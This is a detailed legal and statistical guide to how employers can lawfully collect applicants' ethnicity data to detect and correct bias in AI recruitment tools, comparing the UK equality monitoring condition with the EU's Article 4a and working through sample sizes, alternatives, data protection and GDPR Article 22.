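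Many employers do not realise that the rules on automated decisions apply to them. Most of the 37 employers thought it unlikely that they made such decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 probably did, and all 16 agreed to act on its recommendations. The ICO does not count simple screening questions, such as whether an applicant has the right to work in the UK, because the software only enforces a fixed rule. An employer may still use paragraph 8 to check whether such a question excludes one group more than another.

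The ICO consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions until 29 May 2026. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later that year, before a statutory code of practice.

### Paragraph 8 and Article 4a side by side

| | Paragraph 8 (UK) | Article 4a (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may rely on it | Any controller | Providers and deployers of AI systems and models |
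| Selection methods covered | All, including human recruiters and fixed filters | AI only |
| Categories of data | Ethnicity, religion or belief, health, sexual orientation | All special categories, if the possible bias is likely to cause one of the listed harms |
| Purpose | Identifying and reviewing equality | Detecting and correcting bias |
| Necessity | Necessary | Strictly necessary, and other data cannot do the job effectively |
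| Sharing | No special rule, so the UK GDPR's general rules apply | Other parties may not receive the data or gain access to them |
| Objection | A written notice ends the processing after a reasonable period | No special rule, only the GDPR's general right to object |
| Deletion | The controller sets the period in its policy document | When the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first |
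| Use in decisions about a person | Expressly excluded | No express ban, though the stated purpose implies one |

Article 4a protects the data better than the UK condition because its safeguards are specific, while a British employer can meet the policy document requirement with fairly general promises. Article 4a also clearly allows the employer or vendor to use the data to fix the tool.

Paragraph 8 gives applicants more control and clearly bans using the data for decisions about individuals. Its greatest advantage is that it covers recruiters' decisions as well as the AI tool's. The ICO recommends that an organisation replacing its old decision process with AI consider running both for a while and investigate any significant difference in how they treat protected groups. A British employer can record ethnicity once and use it to compare the tool with its recruiters. An employer in the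 EU would need a national law to use the data to assess its recruiters.

Paragraph 8 also suits long-term monitoring better than Article 4a does. A British employer can plan to ask every year's applicants the same question, as long as it keeps the answers no longer than it needs them. Under Article 4a, an employer must show each time that it strictly needs new data, which makes it harder to notice a tool that becomes biased gradually.

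A company that uses one tool for offices in Leeds and Dublin must follow both British and EU law, but a single procedure can satisfy both. It would apply Article 4a's security, access and deletion rules to all the data, along with the British requirements for a policy document, a right to stop the processing by written notice and a ban on using the data to make decisions about individuals. Each office should calculate its own selection rates and exchange only totals, because a separate company in Leeds could count as another party under Article 4a. Any retraining on ethnic labels should use only the Dublin data.

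## Showing that the data are strictly necessary, with a worked example

British employers that rely on the equality monitoring condition must show that recording applicants' ethnicity is necessary, and employers that rely on Article 4a must show that it is strictly necessary. Employers must make both a legal and a statistical case, because they cannot call data necessary if they cannot use the data to answer their question.

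### What the Court of Justice requires

The fullest account of strict necessity comes from a police case, the Court of Justice's *Ministerstvo na vatreshnite raboti* (2023), C-205/21. An accused person refused to let Bulgarian police take photographs, fingerprints and a DNA sample. Bulgarian law required the police to collect all three from everyone accused of an intentional offence subject to public prosecution, but Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for the police, allows them to use biometric and genetic data "only where strictly necessary".

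The Court read those words as a higher standard than ordinary necessity, and authorities and judges must apply it "with particular rigour". The purpose must be precise enough to assess whether the data serve it. The controller should make sure that less sensitive data would not do, and it must limit the amount of data especially carefully. The importance of the aim also counts. The Bulgarian law failed because it provided for systematic collection without obliging the police to "verify" and "demonstrate" that they strictly needed the data and that no milder measure would work.

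The case concerned the police, but there is good reason to apply its reasoning to employers. Article 4a uses the same words, and in recital 9 the European Parliament and Council state that the article's conditions ensure compliance with the police directive as well as the GDPR. The words can therefore hardly set a lower standard for employers than for the police.

The analogy has limits, because the police can compel people, while an employer running a bias test can let them skip the question. The need for the data also arises differently. In a more recent case, French police detained a man in May 2020 for organising a demonstration without prior notice, and he was fined €300 for refusing to be fingerprinted and photographed. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-371/24* (2026), the Court of Justice held that police may not collect such data systematically and must give clear reasons, even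 if brief, for each decision. An employer cannot explain why it needs an individual applicant's ethnicity, because no single answer matters to a bias test. The nearest equivalent is to give reasons for each test, covering the tool, the group and the set of applicants. A standing rule to ask every applicant would look much more like the collection that the Court rejected.

Condition (a) of Article 4a is stricter than the Court's test in one respect. The Court's test rules out sensitive data only if a less intrusive method would work just as well, whereas condition (a) rules them out if other data would work effectively, even if less well. An employer therefore cannot justify asking about ethnicity by arguing that real answers would be somewhat more accurate.

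Van Bekkum expects developers to struggle to show strict necessity, because preventing discrimination, unlike measuring bias, is not an exact science. An employer can avoid part of this difficulty by defining its purpose as a measurement. "Preventing discrimination in recruitment" is too vague to show how many answers the employer needs. The employer can calculate that number if it asks whether its tool shortlists applicants of Moroccan descent for customer service jobs at a rate at least six percentage points lower than other applicants.

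### A test on 4,000 applicants

Suppose a larger employer runs 4,000 applications for such jobs through its CV-rating tool in a year. Of these applicants, 480 are of Moroccan descent, and the tool shortlists 91 of them, or 19%. It shortlists 880 of the other 3,520, or 25%. The gap is 6 percentage points and the ratio of the two rates is 0.76. At the majority's rate, the tool would have shortlisted 120 applicants of Moroccan descent.

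The employer still has to ask whether the gap could be luck. Applicants differ, so even a tool that treats both groups alike will favour one of them slightly in any given year. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary for this reason:

standard error = √(0.19 × 0.81 / 480 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 3,520) = 0.019, or 1.9 points

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z-score of 3.10. By convention, statisticians regard a z-score above 1.96 as hard to explain by chance, because a fair tool would produce a score at least that far from zero, in either direction, in only about one test in 20. It would produce one as extreme as 3.10 in only about one test in 500.

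The table shows what happens if some applicants don't answer, assuming that those who do are a random selection.

| Who states their ethnicity | Answers from applicants of Moroccan descent | Standard error | z-score | Plausible range for the true gap | Chance of detecting a true 6-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 480 | 1.9 points | 3.10 | 2.2 to 9.8 points | 87% |
| Half | 240 | 2.7 points | 2.19 | 0.6 to 11.4 points | 59% |
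| A quarter | 120 | 3.9 points | 1.55 | −1.6 to 13.6 points | 34% |

With a quarter of the answers, the employer would measure the same gap but could not rule out chance. It also could not conclude that the tool is fair, because the true gap might be as large as 13 points. The last column gives the share of such tests in which the z-score would exceed 1.96 if the true gap were 6 points.

### How many answers are enough

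The law sets no figure for how reliable a test must be. Researchers often plan for an 80% chance of detecting the gap they are looking for. In this example, that requires about 3,260 answers, about 390 of them from applicants of Moroccan descent. Because some applicants will skip the question, the employer can justify asking all 4,000.

Collecting too few answers can also breach strict necessity. If an employer tried to minimise the data by asking only a random quarter of its applicants, it would record the ethnicity of 1,000 people for a test that would miss a 6-point gap two times out of three.

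The same formula shows why the smaller employer discussed earlier, with 60 applicants of Moroccan descent per round, needed three rounds. Its gap between 30% and 20% has a z-score of 1.72 after one round and 2.99 after three.

An employer has to do this calculation before it knows the result, so it must choose the smallest gap it wants to be able to detect. Published population figures can help it estimate how many minority applicants to expect. Detecting a 3-point gap with the same reliability would take about 14,300 applicants, or more than three years of data. An employer that wants this much data should be able to explain why such a small gap matters.

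More data than this would be excessive in several situations:

- If 30% of the 4,000 applicants belonged to the minority instead of 12%, about 1,700 answers would be enough, and the employer should ask a random sample.
- If the first year gives a clear answer, the employer has no reason to collect a second year's data until it changes the tool or the kind of applicant changes.
- If the question is about ethnicity, the employer does not need applicants' religion, and it does not need their exact country of birth if it will only compare two groups.

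After collecting the answers, the employer can also delete the ethnicity data of more than 2,000 people. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, so it could keep the records of all 480 applicants of Moroccan descent and a random 1,440 of the others, and still have an 81% chance of detecting the gap.

### Whether other data could do the job

Data protection authorities expect organisations to consider alternatives before they collect data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, published for consultation in July 2026, list synthetic data among the options to consider first. The guidelines concern companies that gather training data from websites, but the data minimisation principle they apply also covers employers. An employer should consider each of the following alternatives and, if it falls short, note why.

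A vendor could generate synthetic data for 100,000 applicants, label some as being of Moroccan descent and run them all through the tool. The result would be only as good as the sample of real applicants that the data imitate. If that sample contains 120 people of Moroccan descent, the result can't be much more reliable than 120 people allow, however many artificial applicants the vendor adds. A standard error calculated from all 100,000 records would be misleadingly small.

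Synthetic data are more useful after a first test, when the employer could replace its real file with an artificial copy and use that to check later versions of the tool. The copy must not allow anyone to trace a record back to a person. The AI Act seems to treat synthetic data as equivalent to anonymised data, but van Bekkum considers this a mistake by the legislators, because whether the GDPR applies depends on whether someone can link the data to an individual.

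Anonymous or aggregate data are the alternative an employer will find hardest to dismiss. The employer could ask all 4,000 applicants to fill in an anonymous form, and later ask the 971 on the shortlist to fill in another. If everyone answered, 12% of the first group and 9.4% of the second would be of Moroccan descent, and the employer could calculate their 19% selection rate from these shares. It could do the same with figures from Statistics Netherlands.

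The method works only if people answer both forms equally readily. It does not let the employer find out which features of a CV cause the gap, or run old applications through a corrected tool and compare the groups again, because both require a link between ethnicity and application. A form that applicants open from their account on the employer's website may not be anonymous. But an employer that only wants to know whether there is a gap, and can expect most people to answer, will struggle to show that it strictly needs named or numbered records. The safest approach legally would be to start with anonymous forms and collect linked data only if they point to a gap, though asking people repeatedly may mean that fewer respond.

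**Guessed ethnicity.** Guesses based on names are special category data themselves, so they don't avoid the need for an exception. They also distort the result. Suppose that 80% of the people whom the software labels as being of Moroccan descent really are, and that its label is right for 97% of the rest. Each group then contains some members of the other:

- supposed minority: 0.80 × 19% + 0.20 × 25% = 20.2%
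- supposed majority: 0.97 × 25% + 0.03 × 19% = 24.8%

The measured gap shrinks from 6 percentage points to about 4.6, and its z-score falls from 3.10 to 2.3. The ratio of the two rates rises from 0.76 to 0.81, so a tool that fails the American four-fifths rule would now pass.

An employer that knew the error rates could correct for them, but only if the errors were unrelated to the tool's decisions. A tool that reads CVs may react to names. If the tool treated applicants purely according to what their names suggest, the same software would show a gap of about 8 points instead of 4.6. To find out which case applies, the employer needs to know the true ethnicity of at least some applicants. Van Bekkum makes the same point about methods said to work without sensitive data, since someone probably has to check whether the generated labels are correct.

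An outside research panel of paid volunteers can be smaller than the employer's applicant pool because the vendor can choose its composition. With the same selection rates, about 1,490 volunteers, half of them of Moroccan descent, would give the same 80% chance of detection as 3,260 applicants.

But volunteers may differ from the employer's applicants. A national panel, for example, will reveal almost nothing about a setting that favours people who live near the office, because hardly any volunteers do. A panel is therefore a weak substitute for applicants' data when an employer is testing its own settings on its own applicants. It may well be good enough for a vendor that wants to examine a product before selling it, and the vendor could then hardly claim that it strictly needs the data of real applicants who have not consented. The volunteers' ethnicity is still special category data, so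 a panel is arguably not "other data" under condition (a). But the Court's requirement to choose the less restrictive means would lead to the same conclusion about the vendor.

**Census averages.** The employer could combine applicants' postcodes with census figures on the ethnic makeup of each area. Suppose that 1,120 of the 4,000 applicants come from areas where 30% of residents are of Moroccan descent, and the other 2,880 from areas where 5% are. If the applicants have the same ethnic mix as their areas, and the tool shortlists each ethnic group at the same rate in both sets of areas, it will shortlist 23.2% of applicants from the first set and 24.7% from the second. The 6-point gap between ethnic groups becomes a 1.5-point gap between areas, with a standard error of 1.5 points and a z-score of 1.0. The employer would need about 31,000 applicants for an 80% chance of detecting the smaller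 gap.

Comparing postcodes is still worth doing first, because it takes little work and doesn't require data on any individual's ethnicity. If the tool uses postcode directly in its scoring, the difference between areas may be large, and the employer can ask the vendor to remove that feature at once.

There is little evidence on how these methods perform in real companies. *Fairness versus Privacy* (Berendsen and Beauxis-Aussalet, March 2024) called the alternatives "understudied" and noted that most bias detection methods had been tested only in the laboratory. It concluded that proxies, synthetic data and trusted third parties reduce the intrusion but do not remove the need for sensitive data, partly because researchers need such data to validate the alternatives. This supports an employer's case for using real data, but it is a general argument from 2024. An employer that tests its tool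 in 2027 should look for newer studies and cite them in its record, because a method that was unproven when legislators wrote condition (a) may have become effective since.

### When the people who answer are not typical

The table of z-scores assumed that the missing answers were missing at random. In practice, as in the earlier example of consent, rejected applicants may be less willing to answer. Suppose that 65% of the shortlisted applicants of Moroccan descent state their ethnicity, but only 46% of the rejected ones do. The employer then measures this selection rate:

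(0.19 × 0.65) / (0.19 × 0.65 + 0.81 × 0.46) = 0.1235 / 0.4961 = 24.9%

If the majority's willingness to answer does not depend on the outcome, its measured rate stays at 25%, and the gap disappears from the data. More answers of the same kind would only make the employer more confident in the wrong result.

The employer would probably not notice this. In this example, about half of the applicants of Moroccan descent answer. If half of the other applicants do too, the overall response rate is 51% among shortlisted applicants and 49% among rejected ones. The two rates are so close because the minority makes up only 12% of all applicants.

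The error can also make a fair tool look biased. If a tool shortlists 25% of both groups and the two response rates are swapped, rejected applicants of Moroccan descent are more willing to answer than shortlisted ones. They may, for example, want someone to investigate. The measured shortlisting rate for applicants of Moroccan descent is then 19.1%, and the tool seems to have a gap of 6 points between the groups.

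An employer can't correct this error, but it can calculate how large the error would have to be to change its conclusion. The odds of selection in the data equal the true odds multiplied by the response rate of shortlisted applicants divided by that of rejected ones. In the example, the gap disappears if shortlisted applicants of Moroccan descent are 1.42 times as likely to answer as rejected ones, and it halves to 3 points at a ratio of about 1.2. Such ratios are plausible, so an employer with many missing answers should include this calculation when it reports its result. Asking applicants before the tool makes its decision removes the most obvious cause of a difference in response rates, because they can't yet react to the outcome.

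Non-response also affects the case for strict necessity. If an employer knows from an earlier round that only a fifth of applicants answer, it has to change the way it asks or explain why it expects usable data this time.

### Small and intersecting groups

The test needs at least about 340 minority applicants, however many other applicants there are, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 19% and 25%. Most vacancies attract far fewer. Fabris and colleagues cite an average of just over 100 candidates per posting. At that average, an employer would expect about 12 applicants of Moroccan descent for each job and would have to combine about 33 similar vacancies.

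When a group is very small, the data may not be enough to show bias even if the tool rejects everyone in it. If eight Roma people apply and the tool shortlists none of them, the result could be chance. A fair tool that shortlists 25% of all applicants would reject all eight about one time in ten.

Combining characteristics quickly produces groups of this size. Suppose that 24 of the 480 applicants of Moroccan descent are disabled women. At a selection rate of 25%, the tool would shortlist six of them on average. The shortfall would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance only if the tool shortlisted one or none, which happens in about 4% of cases if its true selection rate for them is 19%. The employer would hold the sex, ethnic origin and disability status of 24 people, the last two being sensitive data, for a test that is very unlikely to detect the difference. These are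 also the people a colleague could most easily recognise in the file.

Testing many small groups can also suggest bias where there is none. An employer that compares ten groups with the rest at the usual threshold has up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, even if its tool is completely fair. The employer should therefore decide in advance which groups it has a reason to examine.

Combining vacancies or years is often the only solution, but the employer must compare applicants within each vacancy. Suppose the tool shortlists 50% of both groups for a warehouse job and 10% of both groups for an office job. The warehouse job attracts 40 minority and 1,000 majority applicants, and the office job attracts 160 minority and 1,000 majority applicants. Across both jobs, the tool shortlists 18% of minority applicants and 30% of majority applicants, a gap of 12 percentage points, even though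 the rates are equal for each job. The employer should calculate the gap for each vacancy first and then average the gaps, giving more weight to vacancies with more applicants.

Several employers that use the same tool could also combine their results by sending the vendor their totals. If each has only a few minority applicants, those totals could reveal individuals, so a trusted third party might have to add them up instead.

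### What to record when a test cannot succeed

If the calculation shows that a test is unlikely to give an answer, the employer should not collect the data, because data that would not serve the purpose are not strictly necessary. The GDPR does not require a record of processing that never happens, but a short note explaining the decision is useful because an equality body or a rejected applicant may later ask why the employer did not test its tool.

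| Entry | Example for an employer with 100 applicants a year |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the tool shortlist applicants of Moroccan descent for customer service jobs less often than others? |
| Smallest gap worth finding | 6 percentage points |
| Expected and required numbers | About 12 minority applicants a year, against some 390 for a reliable test |
| Ways to reach the required number | Combining years would take more than three decades; the vendor does not collect totals from its customers |
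| Decision | No question about ethnicity on the application form |
| Other checks | Pairs of invented applications, a review of the scoring criteria, and a request for the vendor's own test results |
| Next review | In a year, or earlier if the vendor starts combining results |

The note should not claim that the tool is free of bias, and neither should an employer that collected data and found no clear gap. Such an employer should report the plausible range for the gap, because "between −1.6 and 13.6 points" gives a very different impression from "no significant difference".

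### From a gap to a finding of discrimination

With a z-score of 3.10, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but statistics cannot show whether the employer can justify the criterion behind it. Van Bekkum notes that the link between measuring bias and deciding whether a case amounts to discrimination is often unclear.

The employer's next step is to find out where the gap comes from. Fabris and colleagues describe several possible causes in hiring, including a preference for graduates of prestigious institutions with particular extracurricular achievements, which tend to reflect family background, and reliance on past experience in industries where some groups have rarely been hired. Suppose the tool gives points for a degree from one of five universities, and the gap nearly disappears when the employer measures it separately among applicants with and without such a degree. The employer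 then knows it would have to defend that criterion, which would be difficult for a customer service job. A requirement to speak the customers' language fluently would be much easier to defend, though the employer would still have to check that the tool measures fluency and doesn't penalise an accent or a foreign school.

A clear gap may be enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer in a lawsuit, even before the employer has found the cause. The employer should therefore record the gap as a measurement, with its range and possible errors, and separately record what it found when it looked for the cause.

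## Collecting the data, protecting them and correcting the tool

An employer that can show it strictly needs data on applicants' ethnicity still has to collect the data, protect them, and correct the tool if it finds a gap. The example is again the employer that receives 4,000 applications a year for customer service jobs. Its tool shortlists 19% of the 480 applicants of Moroccan descent and 25% of the others. The employer operates in an EU country and relies on Article 4a.

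### The procedure in order

| Step | When | Legal requirement it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Before the employer decides to ask anyone | Article 35 GDPR |
| Notice to applicants | Together with the question | Articles 13 and 21 GDPR |
| Optional question with a "prefer not to say" answer | After the applicant submits, before the tool scores | Fairness under Article 5 GDPR, and strict necessity, since distorted answers serve no purpose |
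| Separate, pseudonymised storage | From the first answer | Conditions (b) and (d) of Article 4a |
| Named analysts | Before the first answer arrives | Condition (c) |
| Access log | Each time someone opens the file | Condition (c) |
| Deletion date | Fixed before collection starts | Condition (e) |
| Entry in the record of processing | Reasons written before collection starts, actual deletion noted at the end | Condition (f) and Article 30 GDPR |

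The impact assessment comes first because its findings can still stop the project. Under the European data protection authorities' guidance, two warning signs of high risk usually require one. A bias test has at least two, because it uses sensitive data and combines them with another data set, the tool's decisions. In the assessment, the employer describes the test, explains why it needs the data, includes its calculation of how many answers it needs, lists what could go wrong for applicants and decides what to do about each risk. The employer should also show the draft question to the works council or a few recent applicants, because Article 35 requires controllers to seek the views of the people affected or their representatives where appropriate. If a high risk remains despite all precautions, the employer must consult the data protection authority before starting.

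The notice must cover the purpose, the legal basis, the recipients, the retention period and the applicant's rights. An employer that relies on legitimate interests must also name the interest and point out the right to object separately from the other information. A short text beside the question, with a link to the full notice, could read:

> We use software to sort applications, and we want to check that it treats people of different origins equally. Recruiters and the software cannot see your answer, and it does not affect your application. Two analysts can read your answer, and we will delete it by 30 June 2028. You can skip this question. If you answer, you can object at any time to our using your answer.

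The employer has to put in place the technical measures that make each of these promises true before it publishes them. Applicants have most reason to doubt the sentence about recruiters, and a single wrong setting in the recruitment system can make it false.

The best place for the question is probably the page that confirms the application. Applicants can see there that their application is complete, so skipping the question can't look like leaving a gap in the form. They also don't yet know the result, which could influence whether they answer. The tool must therefore score applications later, for instance overnight.

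"Prefer not to say" should be as easy to choose as any other answer. The option lets the employer distinguish people who refuse to answer from people who never saw the question. If many applicants leave the page without choosing an answer, there may be a problem with the page. If many choose "prefer not to say", the employer has to explain the test better or accept that some people don't want to take part.

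The wording of the question also affects the result. Van Bekkum reports that scholars have long debated whether people should state their own ethnicity or researchers should apply fixed criteria, such as parents' country of birth. There is no established best practice, and van Bekkum considers both approaches compatible with human rights. The Court of Justice has held that no single criterion determines ethnic origin. For a bias test, the choice depends on what the tool might react to. Someone whose grandparents came from Morocco may describe themselves as Dutch, yet a tool that penalises Moroccan surnames would still give them a lower score. A question about family origin would record the Moroccan background, while a question about identity would put the applicant in the majority group and shrink the measured gap. A country-of-birth question, however, misses Roma applicants.

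### Storing, opening and deleting the file

The employer should never hold the answers in the recruitment system. The web form can send each answer directly to a separate database under a random code. The recruitment system exports a file with the same codes, the vacancy, and the tool's score and decision. An analyst joins the two datasets in a closed environment that allows calculations but no downloads, e-mail or copying. Someone else, perhaps the data protection officer's assistant, keeps the list that links codes to names and uses it only when an applicant objects.

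The code alone gives limited protection. If a file shows one applicant of Moroccan descent for a vacancy in a small branch, anyone who worked there can tell who that person is. The analysts should therefore group vacancies before reporting results and leave out any figure for fewer than, say, ten people.

Two analysts are enough, since one can cover for the other. They should sign a confidentiality undertaking and have no part in hiring. The log should record who opened the file, when, and which calculation they ran. Someone other than the analysts has to read the log, because it won't stop misuse if nobody reads it.

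The employer needs the ethnicity data until it has run the old applications through the corrected tool. If it collects answers throughout 2027, analyses them in January 2028 and receives the corrected version in April, 30 June 2028 is a reasonable deletion date. It also needs the applications themselves, but employers in many countries normally delete those of rejected candidates within weeks or months. The employer could keep fewer of them, since the earlier calculation showed that the 480 applications from people of Moroccan descent and a random 1,440 of the others are nearly as informative as all 4,000. It would have to justify the longer retention in its impact assessment and mention it in the notice.

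Deletion must cover backups, test copies and files on the analysts' own computers. The employer can then keep the selection rates, the method and the date of deletion in its records.

### Whether applicants will answer

Employers seldom publish how many applicants answer such questions, and the ICO's study of 37 British employers did not report it either, so the available evidence is indirect. *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a British government advisory body, found that recruitment was relatively mature in collecting data to monitor outcomes, while financial firms had mixed views on collecting such data at all. British applicants have therefore probably been asked such questions before. An employer in a country without that tradition can't assume the same of its applicants.

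The Centre also commissioned opinion polls. Before August 2020, 57% of respondents knew that organisations use algorithms to support decisions about people, and 19% of those who knew disagreed in principle with a "fair and accurate" algorithm helping to make decisions about them. That August, a public controversy broke out over an algorithm used to set exam results. By October, awareness had risen to 62% and disagreement to 23%. The polls suggest that most people do not reject such tools outright and that one scandal changes opinion only a little. But the words "fair and accurate" make agreement more likely, and the figures measure views on the algorithm, not on disclosing sensitive data, so someone may accept software that sorts applications and still refuse to tell an employer their religion.

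Applicants probably refuse to answer because they fear that a recruiter will see their answer, dislike being on file, or doubt that anything will change, though these are guesses. The importance of each reason probably differs between groups.

An employer can find out more by testing two versions of the question, for example one that explains who can read the answers and one that doesn't. It needs about 390 applicants per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the response rate from 50% to 60%. Reaching that number would take this employer about ten weeks. The comparison requires only a count of the applicants who answered each version.

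However, the overall response rate can rise even as fewer minority applicants answer. If the new wording raised the majority's response rate from 50% to 60% but every applicant of Moroccan descent stopped answering, the overall rate would still rise to 53%. The employer should therefore also compare the share of minority applicants among respondents with the share expected from population figures, and treat a sharp drop as a warning.

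### Letting the vendor test without seeing individual records

Employers with few minority applicants could pool their totals through the vendor, but such small totals can reveal individuals. Berendsen and Beauxis-Aussalet describe one solution in which a neutral party holds the sensitive data, runs the analysis on its own premises and returns only the results. Everyone then has to trust that party, and a leak would expose all the data it holds.

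Secure multi-party computation removes the need for a trusted third party, and could also link an employer with a statistics office. In its simplest form, it adds up numbers that the participants keep secret from each other.

Suppose three employers use the same tool, which shortlisted two applicants of Moroccan descent at employer A, five at B and four at C. Each employer splits its number into three random pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two employers. The three pieces add up to the true number, counting only the last three digits of the sum.

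| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Total of the pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A splits 2 | 417 | 830 | 755 | 2,002 |
| Employer B splits 5 | 164 | 513 | 328 | 1,005 |
| Employer C splits 4 | 708 | 151 | 145 | 1,004 |
| Last three digits of each column, sent to the vendor | 289 | 494 | 228 | 1,011 |

The vendor adds 289, 494 and 228 to get 1,011, then ignores the thousand, which leaves 11, the correct total. It learns nothing about the individual employers, and each employer sees only random pieces of the others' numbers. The vendor repeats this for the number of applicants of Moroccan descent and for the two corresponding figures on other applicants, and can then calculate both selection rates.

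The method has several limits:

- Every employer must already hold ethnicity data lawfully, so the technique reduces who sees the data but not the need to collect them.
- An employer that enters a wrong number spoils the total, and nobody can tell which one did.
- With three participants, any two that share their figures can subtract them from the total and learn the third. The more employers take part, the harder this becomes.
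- The vendor learns that a gap exists but not which feature of the CV causes it. More elaborate versions can split whole rows of data instead of totals, but they are slow and need specialists.
- One total can hide a gap that arises from a single employer's settings, and it can mislead if the employers have very different selection rates. The vendor should then ask for totals by type of job.

It is an open question whether random pieces count as sensitive data "accessed by other parties" under condition (d). There is a strong argument that they do not, because a piece on its own contains no information about anybody.

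### Three ways to correct the tool

If one unjustified feature causes most of the gap, the vendor can remove it or reduce its weight without seeing anyone's ethnicity. But often many features each contribute a little, and the three usual correction methods then all use ethnicity, though at different stages.

**Reweighting the training data.** The vendor gives some past records more influence than others when it retrains the tool. Suppose recruiters invited 15% of 1,000 past applicants of Moroccan descent and 25% of 9,000 others, which is 24% overall. Each record's weight is the number of records with the same ethnicity and outcome that one would expect if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

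| | Invited | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants of Moroccan descent | 150 records, weight 240 / 150 = 1.60 | 850 records, weight 760 / 850 = 0.89 |
| Other applicants | 2,250 records, weight 2,160 / 2,250 = 0.96 | 6,750 records, weight 6,840 / 6,750 = 1.01 |

With these weights, both groups have an invitation rate of 24%, so the tool is less likely to associate features common in the minority with rejection.

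Reweighting corrects the totals but not the individual judgements behind them. If recruiters invited the wrong 150 people, the tool learns to favour similar candidates. The problem is worse for tools that learn from the careers of people already hired. Fabris and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which staff ratings and dismissals become training data for the next hiring tool, and cite evidence that stereotypes may bias supervisors against female and black employees.

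The weights used in reweighting are special category data too. Each of the four weights belongs to one group, so a record with a weight of 1.60 can only be that of an invited applicant of Moroccan descent. An employer that sends the vendor only the weights is therefore still sharing ethnicity data.

**A fairness constraint in training.** Normally a vendor trains a tool to make as few prediction errors as possible. It can instead minimise

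prediction error + λ × (difference between the groups' average scores)²

where λ (lambda) is a number the vendor chooses. At zero, training ignores the gap. As λ rises, the tool accepts more errors in exchange for a smaller gap. The vendor tries several values and picks the lowest one that brings the gap into an acceptable range.

There is a risk that the tool will satisfy the formula in the easiest way, which may be to identify minority applicants by proxy and raise their scores. It might, for instance, start rewarding Arabic in jobs that don't require it. That would help a majority applicant who studied Arabic but not an applicant of Moroccan descent who leaves it off the CV. The vendor should check which features count for more after retraining and whether the job explains the change.

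**Different cut-offs for different groups.** The tool stays the same, but the employer lowers the pass mark for the disadvantaged group, for example from 70 points to 66. If the employer keeps the shortlist at 971 places and gives both groups the same selection rate, about 26 more applicants of Moroccan descent are shortlisted and about 26 others drop out. If it leaves the majority's pass mark unchanged, 29 more applicants of Moroccan descent are shortlisted, nobody drops out, and recruiters read 29 more CVs.

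This method is inexpensive and precise, and it requires no retraining. But it is the only one of the three that requires each new applicant's ethnicity when the decision is made. The answers would have to go into the tool, so the notice could no longer state that they don't. Applicants who prefer not to say would face the ordinary pass mark, so the question would not really be optional.

Article 4a is a poor basis for using different cut-offs for different ethnic groups. The data must be strictly necessary, which is hard to argue while the vendor could retrain the tool or drop a feature. The employer must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, but with cut-offs that depend on ethnicity, the correction is never complete and the employer needs new data every day.

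For some tools, cut-offs may be technically the easiest option left. Punzi and colleagues examine recruitment systems that build on another company's general-purpose AI model without further training. They find that the vendor may not get the technical information it needs to show compliance. A vendor that didn't train the model can't easily reweight the training data. But it can change what the system extracts from a CV before the model compares it with the job description, or how the system turns that comparison into a score. It should try both before anyone considers treating groups differently.

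### When a score counts as an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 22(4), such decisions may not be based on special category data unless the person has given explicit consent or Article 9(2)(g) applies, with suitable safeguards in either case. This rule can affect a repaired hiring tool only if the tool makes such decisions, so the employer must first determine whether it does.

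The leading case is the Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA refused to disclose how it weighted the factors in her score, and argued that its business partners made the actual decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because banks drew strongly on it and a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Otherwise nobody would owe the woman an explanation, since the bank didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA could say it hadn't made the decision.

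The Court also pointed to recital 71 of the GDPR, which gives recruitment without human intervention as an example of a decision that people should not have to face. The example employer's recruiters read only the 971 shortlisted applications, so the tool alone rejects the other 3,029. Having recruiters glance at the list would change little if they almost always followed the score. A vendor that only processes data for the employer doesn't become the decision-maker under SCHUFA, but one that scores candidates as a controller and sells the scores to several employers is in much the same position as the credit agency.

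According to the judgment, Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and applies even if the applicant never invokes it. The employer therefore needs one of three grounds before the question of sensitive data arises. The decision must be necessary for a contract with the applicant, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the applicant's explicit consent. Consent is a weak ground in hiring, and necessity is easier to argue for 100,000 applications than for 4,000. Many employers would do better to give recruiters the time and authority to overrule the tool.

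Article 22 of the GDPR may still change. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal included a revision of it, but the Council's draft compromise appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The present text applies to employers until legislators change it.

### Which repairs Article 22(4) blocks

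Different cut-offs for different ethnic groups clearly fall under Article 22(4), since the tool would select or reject applicants partly because of their ethnicity. Article 4a rests on Article 9(2)(g) and permits processing to detect and correct bias in a system, but it doesn't authorise automated decisions about applicants. It also lacks the safeguards that go with such decisions, such as the right to human intervention and to contest the outcome. If employers could rely on it to justify different cut-offs, they could easily avoid Article 22(4), because any use of ethnicity in a decision could pass as a correction. Explicit consent remains available, with the weaknesses it has throughout recruitment.

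Reweighting and fairness constraints seem to be compatible with Article 22(4), because the finished tool doesn't receive the new applicant's ethnicity. One could object that the provision doesn't specify whose sensitive data it covers, and that a tool adjusted using other people's ethnicity makes decisions based on special category data. But the Court explained in SCHUFA that Article 22 protects people from the risks of automated evaluation, including discriminatory effects. Forbidding a correction that reduces those effects and uses no sensitive data about the applicant would defeat that purpose. No court seems to have ruled on this.

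A repaired tool can still violate Article 22(4) if it infers ethnicity from other features. The Court interprets special category data to include sensitive information that can be deduced from other data, so a tool that favours Arabic speakers to close a gap comes close to using ethnic origin itself. Checking the features after retraining therefore helps with data protection as well as accuracy.

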